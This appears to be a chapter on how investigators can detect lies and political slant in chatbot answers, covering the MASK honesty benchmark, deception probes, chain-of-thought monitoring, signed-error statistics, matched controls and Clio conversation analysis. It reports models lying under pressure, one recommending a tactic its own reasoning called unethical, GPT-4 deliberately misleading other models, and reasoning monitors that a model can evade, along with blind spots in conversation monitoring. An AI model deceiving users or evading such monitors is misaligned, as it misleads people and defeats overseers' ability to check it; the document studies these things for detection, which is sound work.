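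Among the leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6 percent) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0 percent). Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the verdict in 83.6 percent of the cases in which it had clearly lied or been honest.

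Some newer models do much better. Honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard range from about 42 to 96 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 when it reasons before answering. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a score of 95.4 for Claude Mythos Preview. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports that two of seven recent models were far more honest than expected for their size, but does not name them. Most of the others still followed the old pattern.

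The score is the share of examples without a lie, so it also rises when a model evades the question or has no clear belief. Scale Labs puts such responses at roughly 25 to 35 percent, depending on the model. Because the prompts are designed to provoke lies, a model that lies in response to half of them does not lie in half of its ordinary conversations. In some of the prompts, a user openly asks for disinformation, which is misuse.

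Someone trying to explain a single false claim will find the procedure more useful than the score. They open a new conversation, remove any persona or leading assumption, and ask about the same fact several times and in several ways. If the answers contradict one another, the model probably invented the claim. If they all repeat the falsehood, the model has probably learned it. If they are consistently true, something in the original conversation produced the false answer, possibly the user's own opinion, which models tend to echo, or an instruction in the system prompt.

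She can also repeat the original question with an added instruction to be honest. Ren and colleagues found that this raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 points. If the false claim disappears, that suggests the model can produce the truth, although the instruction may only have made it more cautious.

A gap between a model's statement and its neutral answer does not prove that anyone planned it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained a small Llama model on wrong answers to mathematical problems. Its honesty score on one part of MASK was 34.3, compared with 56.9 after training on correct answers. Incorrect medical advice had a similar effect. In another experiment, a Qwen model's honesty fell by 25 percent when incorrect medical advice made up only 1 percent of the training data. The Llama model's honesty fell by only 8 percent,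 and one kind of bad data raised a score. Still, a company that fails to remove bad examples from its training data could make its model less honest by accident.

The more serious problem for detecting a campaign is that MASK treats the neutral answer as sincere. The victims of a model-run campaign ask neutral questions, so the falsehoods would appear in the neutral answers. If a model told everyone the same lie, its neutral answers would match its other answers, and the procedure would record the lie as a mistaken belief. Indirect questions can partly solve this. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will also use that fact when asked for directions from the south of France to the capital. If a model denies a fact when asked directly but relies on it in related tasks, it probably isn't denying the fact out of ignorance. If its answers are consistent everywhere, indirect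 questions can't settle whether the false claim is a lie or a mistake.

MASK also counts only explicit false statements, but a model can mislead in subtler ways. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 help other models with a reading test. They told it to mislead subtly in one condition and to argue for a wrong answer in another. Deceptive help cut accuracy by up to 23 percent compared with truthful help. Showing the other models more of the original text reduced the loss in accuracy but did not eliminate it.

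### Looking for deception inside the model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is deceptive. In principle, a probe could distinguish a sincere mistake from a lie even if the two answers were identical.

Activations seem to contain relevant information. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work in which larger models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers matched their accuracy reasonably well. When Ren and colleagues shifted a Llama model's activations towards those it produced under instructions to be honest, its honesty score rose by 13.1 points. Building a probe that detects deception wherever it occurs is much harder.

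*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the shortcomings of early deception probes. Researchers mostly tested the first ones on ready-made factual statements rather than on deceptive answers the model had written itself. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of contrasting instructions to detect the intention to lie. Later tests showed that these probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. The probes may have learned to tell creative writing from factual writing, which would be of little help when a chatbot gives a false answer about a petition in a factual tone.

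Farquhar and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a simpler task, predicting whether an answer was wrong. Their classifier, trained on activations, achieved an average AUROC of 0.687, well below that of semantic entropy, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset from the training questions. Transfer is probably at least as difficult for deception, because developers have plenty of confirmed wrong answers to train on but very few confirmed lies from ordinary use. They have to create the examples, and a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to treat it as true, in which case it isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors on specially trained models whose beliefs the researchers have verified.

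A high probe score is a reason to investigate further, and the investigator should first compare it with the scores of true answers on the same subject and in the same style. If the true answers score just as high, the probe is probably responding to the subject. A low score is weak evidence that the claim was a mistake, since the probe may not have been trained on this kind of deception. Most outsiders cannot run the test because it requires access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give.

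### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this can be the most direct evidence of whether a false claim is a mistake. If the right figure appears in the reasoning and a wrong one appears in the answer, ignorance cannot explain the error. Hu and colleagues describe a model that identified a misleading advertising strategy as unethical in its reasoning, then recommended it anyway.

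However, the written reasoning may leave out whatever led to the false answer. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the documentation that accompanied GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which a model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it under ordinary conditions and in adversarial tests that encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

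OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The evidence that such models could evade monitoring came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed them to do so. In Astra's system card, OpenAI adds that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that require less reasoning. That last finding is reassuring for long, complicated tasks, but less so for simple factual questions, which a model can answer with little reasoning. Slanted answers to such questions may well be among the cases where monitoring is weakest.

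Reasoning may become harder to read in future models. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI used looped Transformers in Astra. Looped Transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

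If a model's reasoning includes an admission that the claim is false, that is strong evidence that the claim was not a mistake, but the lack of an admission proves little. Outsiders may not see the full reasoning, because some developers withhold or censor it.

### One claim taken through the tests

DeepSeek claimed that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach the president, citing the Russian outlet Sputnik. This claim is a good candidate for these tests. The results that follow are hypothetical.

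Suppose an investigator asks the question in Mandarin ten times. The chatbot gives the same figure nine times and once replies that it cannot find a reliable number. The entropy is 0.33, and the nine matching answers make it unlikely that the chatbot invented the figure on the spot. It could have taken the number from Sputnik, learned it in training or been instructed to use it.

She then turns off web search and asks neutrally whether such a petition exists. A third of Taiwan's population is nearly eight million people, so she also asks about the largest petitions in the country's history. Suppose the model now consistently answers that it knows of no petition on that scale. Turning off search also removed the Sputnik article, so although the result resembles the gap that MASK measures, the model may have relied on a published source over its own training. That is often the right thing to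 do, since a petition could be more recent than the training data.

The chatbot's written reasoning might help the investigator decide between these explanations. If the chatbot wrote that Sputnik reports the figure and that the answer should therefore include it, it probably made a mistake about the source. If it wrote that the figure is false but that the answer should present it as true, it has deceived its user. If the investigator finds the first kind of reasoning, she may also be able to run a probe, since DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models. If the probe gives the answer a fairly high deception score, but gives similar scores to accurate answers in Mandarin about Taiwanese politics, the result adds nothing to the case against the chatbot.

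The best explanation for these results is that DeepSeek's chatbot trusted a bad source. But a chatbot could accept Sputnik's claims about Taiwan without question while carefully checking Taiwanese newspapers' claims about China. Each error would look like an honest mistake, but all of them would favour Beijing. Even a confession in the chatbot's reasoning would prove only that it had deceived one user about one petition. To find out whether the error is part of a pattern, the investigator has to give the chatbot false claims that favour each side and record which it accepts.

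## Testing whether errors on a topic favour one side

A high error rate shows poor quality, but it doesn't show slant unless the errors mostly favour one side. A chatbot that gets 2 percent of its claims about Taiwan wrong, with nearly all the errors favouring Beijing, is more slanted than one that gets 5 percent wrong with errors split evenly between Beijing and Taipei. Measuring slant requires recording which side each false claim favours. It also requires estimating how lopsided the errors would be without a campaign, which is harder.

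### Signed errors

A signed error is a false claim recorded with the side it favours. The false claim that more than a third of Taiwan's people petitioned to impeach their president would count as +1 because it helps Beijing. An invented Chinese military defeat would count as −1, and a wrong date for a typhoon as 0. If 130 errors favour Beijing and 70 favour Taipei, the average is (130 − 70) / 200 = 0.3, on a scale from −1 to +1. Errors marked 0 count towards the error rate but not this average.

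Graders should not know which slant the investigator suspects, because they might resolve doubtful cases to fit that suspicion. The investigator can divide the work between two groups, with the first checking whether each claim is true without knowing which model made it. The second group receives only the false claims, mixed with false claims from other models and about other subjects, and decides which side each one favours. Replacing the names with "Country A" and "Country B" helps, though graders will still recognise many events. Two people should grade each claim independently, following rules that the investigator wrote before anyone saw the answers.

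A badly chosen rule can by itself create a slant in the errors. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to label news articles as left, right or centre and counted the mistakes in each direction. On elections, all four leaned right, with scores from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.48 for GPT. On race and racism, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini leaned left, with Gemini furthest left at −0.61. No model leaned significantly either way on abortion. A model that favoured one party would probably lean the same way across topics.

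However, their rule counted a right-wing article labelled "centre" as a leftward error but did not count a left-wing article labelled "centre" as a rightward error. A model that called everything centrist would therefore have appeared to lean left. Gemini used the centre label for partisan articles more than the other models, and it had the most leftward score on all five topics.

### Why an even split can be the wrong baseline

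Suppose an investigator suspects that a chatbot favours China in disputes with its neighbours. She collects 10,000 claims from its answers, and graders find that 200 are false. Of these, 130 favour China and 70 favour a neighbour. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, she would expect about 100 each way, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. The count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above 100, and a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would have a probability of about 3 in 100,000.

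She can rule out luck as the cause of the uneven split in errors, but honest mistakes may also split unevenly. She therefore asks the same questions about India and its neighbours and again collects 10,000 claims.

| Hypothetical topic | Errors favouring the larger country | Errors favouring a neighbour | Share favouring the larger country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and its neighbours | 130 | 70 | 65% |
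| India and its neighbours | 120 | 80 | 60% |

If the chatbot's errors favoured both large countries at the same rate, a difference of at least five points would still appear by chance about 30 percent of the time, so the difference is not significant. The chatbot may simply make errors that favour large countries, perhaps because they publish more than small ones. She should have tested whether the errors favour China more than errors about a similar dispute favour the country in China's position, instead of comparing them with an even split.

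The comparison does not clear the chatbot, because 200 errors per topic are too few to measure such a small difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 14 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of five points, she would need nearly 1,500 errors on each topic, or about 73,000 graded claims. The control also doesn't change what readers see. Errors in China's favour still outnumber the others by 60 in 10,000 claims, and estimates of how many minds the chatbot changes should use this net slant of 0.6 percent.

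The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they often are not. If the 200 errors were 40 different falsehoods that the chatbot repeated five times each, the split would be 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time even without any slant. Some questions also allow mistakes in only one direction. If a country has never used a certain weapon, any wrong answer about how often it did so will count against that country.

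*Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the closest published study to this example, used 21,727 American news articles. Llama 3 wrote a neutral question about each article, and four models answered using only the article. One program flagged sentences in the answers that the article did not support, and another classified these as left- or right-leaning. Overall, 67.5 percent of the unsupported sentences were classified as left-leaning, as were 63.2 percent of those in answers about articles from right-leaning sources. GPT-4o-mini made fewer unsupported statements than DeepSeek's model (7.8 percent of sentences compared with 21.3), but the share of them that leaned left was only slightly lower (66.9 percent compared with 69.8).

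Wang and colleagues compared these shares with an even split. Their classifier labelled 53.4 percent of a balanced set of articles left-leaning, and they argue that this lean is too small to explain the result. That is probably right if the lean is the same on single sentences, but they trained the classifier on articles, so its lean on sentences may be different. They could have checked by classifying the supported sentences in the same answers. If 67 percent of those were also labelled left-leaning, the errors would lean no further left than the supported sentences. An unsupported sentence can also be true, since an article may not mention the fact.

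### Building matched controls

A matched control is a comparison question, topic or group of users that matches the one being tested in everything except the feature suspected of causing the slant. The investigator usually makes one by swapping a name. If she suspects that a chatbot favours a country, she asks about a petition against that country's president and then about one against another country's president. For a party, she can ask about ministers from each side who were convicted of corruption. For a company, such as the chatbot's own developer, she can ask about its product failures and then about a rival's.

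*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 such pairs, including Obama and Reagan, and socialism and capitalism. It also cites a study by Huff and Lucas in which models were more likely to call a hypothetical attack terrorism if the attacker was Muslim rather than Christian, or right-wing rather than left-wing. No political party obviously gains from both differences, so a model can treat people unequally without consistently favouring one party.

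Real subjects never match perfectly. Obama and Reagan governed in different decades and did different things, so accurate answers about them will differ. The investigator can first ask simple questions about each subject, such as dates and election results, to see whether the model answers equally accurately about both. She can also write a fictional news report about a border incident and give the model two versions, one in which China fired first and one in which India did. Only the names differ, so the answers should otherwise be the same. However, this test would miss a slant that comes from what the model has learned about real events.

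The investigator should use several comparison countries as controls, because any single one may have peculiarities. Other models can also serve as controls. If every chatbot makes the same pro-China errors, the developer of one of them is unlikely to be responsible, though a polluter such as the Pravda network could have influenced them all. The investigator should test topics separately, since an average over many topics could hide misleading answers on just one. But when dozens of topics are tested, some will show lopsided errors by chance, and the threshold for raising an alarm has to allow for that.

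### Whether models favour their home countries

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested language models for national favouritism in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In March 2025 they asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on four areas of policy. They collected 1,200 responses from DeepSeek and up to 10,000 from the other models.

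DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the three Western models did, and it also rated Vladimir Putin higher. The researchers would have missed this lean without the Western models as a control, because DeepSeek's ratings did not seem to favour China when compared with one another. It rated Xi no higher on average than the other leaders and consistently lower than Emmanuel Macron, and among countries and regions it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. The French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

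DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favourably in Chinese than in English, especially in the simplified script used in mainland China. GPT-4o's ratings varied by language in a broadly similar way, although it rated Xi much lower overall. This suggests that Chinese text influences models wherever they are built, as Waight and colleagues found with state media.

Ratings are opinions, so Chang and colleagues also tested false claims. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard each leader, then asked how far the models agreed with one flattering and one hostile falsehood about him. The more favourable the instruction, the more both models agreed with the flattering claims. The instruction had less effect on their agreement with the hostile claims. GPT-4o agreed with these much less often than with the flattering ones, whatever the instruction, with little variation. DeepSeek's disagreement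 with the hostile claims about Xi and Macron hardly changed.

If a model accepts false praise of leaders more readily than false attacks on them, its errors will favour whichever leader the test covers. A test that covers only Xi would then find pro-Xi errors even in a model with no bias towards him. Repeating the test with the same questions about Macron would show errors in Macron's favour too.

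In the falsehood test, the researchers told the models whom to favour, so the results are better evidence of what a system prompt could do. They do not show whether DeepSeek favours China without being told to. The claims were also badly matched. The flattering falsehood about Putin was that he rides bears, and the hostile one was that he ordered the destruction of all COVID-19 vaccine stockpiles. The flattering claim about Donald Trump, that he didn't lose the 2020 election, is nearly the same as the hostile claim about Joe Biden, that he stole it. A better test would give the models the same invented award and the same invented scandal for every leader, with no instruction about whom to favour.

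### The paired-prompt test of political even-handedness

A model can also favour one side by helping it more. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, most of them from American politics. The prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help, written from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether each response acknowledged the other side and whether the model refused.

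Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). 46 percent of Opus 4.1's responses acknowledged opposing views, compared with 31 percent of Llama 4's. Refusals were rare, and Llama 4 had the highest rate at 9 percent.

Readers may distrust a developer that uses its own model to grade its own model, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. The two models could still both be wrong, because they may share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response only said that the issue was complex,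 or when one side's essay was clearly more persuasive. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on which model graded it.

The conditions were also not quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which tells it to be even-handed, and GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, and that the test covers only single answers to short prompts.

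A bigger limitation for detecting a campaign is that the published scores do not show which side received the weaker answers. A model that treats a third of the pairs unequally but favours each side equally often is inconsistent rather than slanted. An investigator could check for a slant by recording which side each unequal pair favours, as she would with errors. Another limitation is that the users in the test ask for one-sided material, whereas a campaign's victims do not.

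### Slant without false statements

As the conspiracy experiments showed, a model can mislead people largely with true statements. It might list a policy's costs and omit its benefits, or present an extreme supporter as typical. Phan and colleagues sort 38 such techniques into seven categories. Framing can work through word order alone. A speech that "was well received but contained controversial claims" sounds worse than one that "contained controversial claims but was well received". Selective doubt means demanding strong evidence from one side while accepting the other's claims without question.

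Bias can be hard to see in a single answer, so Phan and colleagues compare a model's answers to matched prompts. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed many harms that it attributed to the religion and its institutions. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered to criticise particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either reply is defensible by itself, but the model applied a different standard to each religion.

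Phan and colleagues score models on sentiment consistency, which is whether the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric and framing, and on helpfulness consistency, which is how directly and fully the model answers. A model that hedges everything can do well on the first but will do badly on the second, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user asks for will have the opposite problem. They also ran Anthropic's paired prompts, on which most leading models still did well.

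| Model | Anthropic's paired prompts | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 passes one test of even-handedness and does badly on the other, so a claim that a model is unbiased means little unless we know which test was used. The low sentiment scores may exaggerate the problem, because the subjects in a pair differ and a judge with 38 techniques to look for will usually find one. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for these scores, including its own, although Phan and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models in the same order. Their score, like Anthropic's, measures the size of the difference but not its direction.

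Researchers can also count how often a model presents only one side. The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises the results. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 percent and presented both sides in the rest.

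The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication in which GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from about 80 percent to 62 percent without the word limit. It fell to 34 percent without any of the Post's instructions, and to 15.8 percent when the author also removed questions on which one party's voters overwhelmingly reject the position assigned to them. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38 percent to zero.

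A model could present both sides every time and still always recommend the left-wing policy, as a commenter on the essay points out. When other models graded GPT-5.5's remaining answers more strictly, 72.6 percent showed at least a slight preference for the left. The same answers can look almost balanced or mostly slanted, depending on what the graders count.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for omission in single answers rather than pairs. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A model graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage, unjustified refusal and presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own. OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations this way and estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of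 political bias.

That percentage offers little reassurance because its denominator includes recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. For a popular topic, a net slant of that size could exceed the limits we calculated earlier for a monitor.

### Innocent causes of a consistent lean

A lean towards one side in the errors, even if it remains after a good control, does not prove a campaign, because several ordinary features of language models also produce such a lean. An investigator can test for each cause by checking the predictions that follow from it.

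A model trained on far more text from one side will tend to favour that side when it guesses. The lean should then be strongest where the model has the least information, and it should shrink when the model receives good information. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in the DeepSeek and Llama models, whose unsupported sentences were more likely to lean left when the model was less certain of its words. Mistral showed no such pattern. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests models as sources of information about German and Dutch parties, found that models treated the German parties almost equally when they had good material to work from. Without it, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke than on the other German parties.

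A developer's campaign, by contrast, could distort facts that the model knows well and keep distorting them after the user supplies the correct document. This test cannot rule out a polluter, because a polluter works by making the text unbalanced.

**Common misconceptions.** TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, consists of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful, apparently because they had learned human misconceptions better. Models have changed a lot since then, but the explanation is still useful. If an error comes from a learned misconception, many people should already believe it, and the model's errors on other subjects should not help the same side. Falsehoods that hardly anyone believed before the model stated them are harder to explain this way.

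A model that simply agrees with its users could make errors that favour one side without having any preference of its own. If 65 percent of the users who reveal an opinion support China, such a model could produce the 130-to-70 split. OpenAI found little bias in response to neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias in response to emotionally charged ones, which it partly attributes to answers that amplify the user's stance. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones. The investigator can test for agreement by asking the same question neutrally and from both sides, or by varying who the user appears to be, as *ConsistencyAI* (2025) does to check whether different demographic groups receive the same facts. A model that echoes its users should change sides when they do, whereas a model running a campaign would also mislead neutral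 users and those who hold the opposite view.

Caution can make a model's errors favour one side, because developers train models to avoid harmful content, and false claims that seem harmful may be more common on one side of a dispute. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 refused to write in support of potentially harmful claims, such as that 5G causes COVID-19, but readily wrote against them. When it had to judge claims without outside information, it answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them. If caution is the cause, the model should refuse equally harmful claims whichever side they help. A model that protects one government will refuse to discuss that government's scandals but freely discuss similar scandals elsewhere. The two causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. DeepSeek's written reasoning about Xi included a plan to avoid commenting on domestic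 policies, but its answer then praised his leadership, which caution alone would not explain.

The LessWrong essay suggests that models may also lean left on American politics because they give weight to expert consensus, serve users in many countries, and may associate ordinary conservative views with the hateful material that developers train them to avoid. These are plausible guesses, but the replication does not test them. The essay also cites Fulay and colleagues' finding that training a model to prefer true statements can make it lean slightly left. People disagree about whether that lean is a bias or a result of accuracy when one side is wrong more often.

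### When people dispute what is true

An error can be counted as favouring one side only if people agree that the claim is false. Nobody seriously disputes the number of signatures on a petition, but many political questions mix facts with values, and the facts themselves may be uncertain. The investigator then has to choose a standard for what counts as false, and her choice can determine whether the errors appear to favour one side.

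An investigator could use professional fact-checkers, as Chang and colleagues did to find false claims. Fact-checkers publish reasons for their verdicts, but they choose which claims to check, usually ones already circulating. If they check one side's claims more often, the test will give the chatbot more chances to err in that side's favour. They may also miss a new falsehood that only the chatbot spreads.

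A panel of experts can judge new claims and say how certain it is. However, people who already distrust experts will distrust the panel, and it may have a political lean. Choosing members whom both sides nominate would help, but it would leave many claims undecided. I expect the most heated topics to have the most undecided claims.

Another option is to test for balance without considering truth. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) at the University of Colorado objects to this in OpenAI's test, arguing that nobody needs both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. It also argues that slanting a question changes what is being asked, so the slanted version may deserve a different answer. The Decoder makes a related objection to the Post's test, in which some of the right-leaning positions conflicted with scientific consensus.

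Public opinion can separate live disputes from fringe ones. The LessWrong essay keeps a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. But a falsehood can pass that threshold if enough people believe it, so a successful campaign could make its own false claim count as a legitimate dispute. Opinion also changes over time. According to the essay, most Republicans once cited the evidence against tariffs, so a model that kept citing it would seem to have drifted left.

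To make a model more consistent, Phan and colleagues train it towards the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They admit that the midpoint need not be the consensus position, and that it will be off-centre if the two answers are not equally extreme. A supplied document, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, gives graders a clear reference, but if the model corrects a mistake in the document, they will count the correction as an error.

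For most investigations, it makes sense to measure signed errors only on claims that can be checked against records both sides accept, such as dates, votes and court rulings. Investigators can use matched prompts for disputed questions, because these test whether a model applies the same standard to both sides without requiring a judgement about who is right. If a lean appears under only one reference standard, the investigator should also publish the results under the others.

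## What to record from users' conversations

The tests described so far use questions that an investigator wrote, so they can miss a slant on a subject nobody thought to test. They also can't show what a chatbot brings up unprompted while helping someone with something else. A developer can look for both in real conversations if it records the right details. It needs details of accurate answers as well as false ones, because measuring a slant requires knowing what share of all answers show it.

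Suppose a user asks a travel company's chatbot, in Mandarin, to plan a weekend in Taipei. The chatbot suggests some museums and adds that there may be protests, because a third of the population has signed a petition to impeach the president. An analyst could record this exchange as follows.

| Field | Entry | Explanation the field can help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Travel; Taiwanese politics | Users mostly ask about subjects where mistakes favour one side |
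| Checkable claim | A third of Taiwanese people signed the petition | One repeated mistake looks like many |
| Truth and side favoured | False; favours Beijing | The mistakes fall evenly on both sides |
| Who raised it | The model | The user asked for the falsehood or already believed it |
| Sources and tool results | A Sputnik article | The model trusted a bad source |
| Model version | Exact version and date | A recent update caused the slant |
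| System prompt | The travel company's prompt | An operator's instructions caused the slant |
| Language | Mandarin | The slant comes from text in one language |
| User group | New user, no saved notes | The slant reaches only some users |
| What the user did next | Asked about hotels | Users noticed the falsehood and rejected it |

The analyst tests most of these explanations by comparing conversations that differ in one field. If the false claims continue when the chatbot cites no sources, bad sources can't be the whole explanation. If they appear in products with different system prompts, no single operator's instructions can explain them. If they were just as common before the latest update, the update didn't cause them.

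A chatbot will word the same claim differently in different answers, so the analyst should record each claim in a standard form. Otherwise, repeats of one falsehood will look like separate errors. To catch slants that involve no false statements, the analyst can also list in advance the main facts that support each side of the most popular topics, and record which ones each answer includes.

### Why unprompted claims matter most

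Misuse and agreement both start with something the user said, whereas the falsehoods in a campaign come from the model. Sorting false claims by what the user said beforehand can therefore help an analyst tell these cases apart. In this hypothetical example, two chatbots each make 300 errors that favour Beijing and 100 that favour Taipei.

| What the user had said | Chatbot A: errors for Beijing / Taipei | Chatbot B: errors for Beijing / Taipei |
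|---|---|---|
| Asked for the false claim | 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Expressed the false belief | 200 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Asked a neutral question | 35 / 35 | 160 / 30 |
| Had not mentioned the subject | 5 / 5 | 60 / 10 |

Chatbot A's errors favour Beijing because more of its users favour Beijing than oppose it. When users reveal no opinion, its errors split evenly. Chatbot B's errors lean most heavily towards Beijing when users have neither asked for false claims nor revealed an opinion, so neither misuse nor a tendency to agree with users can explain the lean. Unintentional error could still explain it, so the analyst also needs a matched control.

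The bottom row is especially informative because the model chose the subject as well as the claim. True claims of this kind are also worth recording, because a chatbot that mentions Taiwanese scandals to travellers but never mentions Chinese ones to people visiting Beijing is slanted even if every scandal is real.

It can be hard to tell whether a claim was unprompted. A user may have expressed an opinion weeks ago, and the assistant may have kept a note of it, so the record should include any saved notes that the model received. The wording of a question can also hint at an opinion. In doubtful cases, it makes sense to record the claim as prompted. The analyst may then miss part of a campaign, but any slant in the remaining unprompted claims will be harder to explain as the model agreeing with the user.

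### How Clio analyses conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and a developer can't have its staff read millions of such conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without anyone reading them.

Clio first extracts a few attributes, or facets, from each conversation. A program can count the messages, while a language model identifies the language and writes a short summary, for example of what the user wanted. The model has instructions to leave out private information. Clio then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm called k-means groups summaries with similar embeddings into clusters. A large dataset may produce thousands of clusters.

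Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories that an analyst can explore on a map.

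In a test on 5,000 raw conversations, about 10 percent contained information that could identify a person or a specific group, compared with about 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Because the descriptions are free text, Tamkin and colleagues could not guarantee privacy mathematically, so they rely on tests like this one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how private information could be extracted from such descriptions.

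Clio is also fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right category. People also checked 100 summaries of randomly chosen real conversations and found 93 accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations about several subjects, and they sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

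That weakness matters for detecting slant. Clio's first step would probably summarise the Taipei conversation as a request for help planning a trip, and leave out the petition. The analyst can change the question Clio answers, so she should ask what the model claimed about politics and whether the user had brought up the subject, rather than what the user wanted.

### What minimum group sizes hide

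*CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Suppose a sample contains 3,000 conversations about an election in a small country, and in 30 of them (1 percent) the model favours one candidate with the same false claim. Even if Clio put all 30 in one cluster, it would discard the cluster for being too small.

More likely, Clio would scatter the slanted conversations among clusters about polling stations, party programmes and past results. Tamkin and colleagues assume clusters of about 100 conversations when they estimate what Clio costs to run. A slant in 1 percent of answers would then affect about one conversation per cluster, and the cluster's description would reflect the other 99. Lowering the minimum cluster size would not help. The analyst would have to group conversations by the claims the model made.

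Minimum sizes are most likely to hide slants in languages with few users, on obscure topics, or towards small groups of people. They can also hide a campaign in its first days, when few users have encountered it. Privacy checks can hide campaigns too. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards may keep Clio from finding some discussions of public figures or organisations, which are obvious subjects for a campaign.

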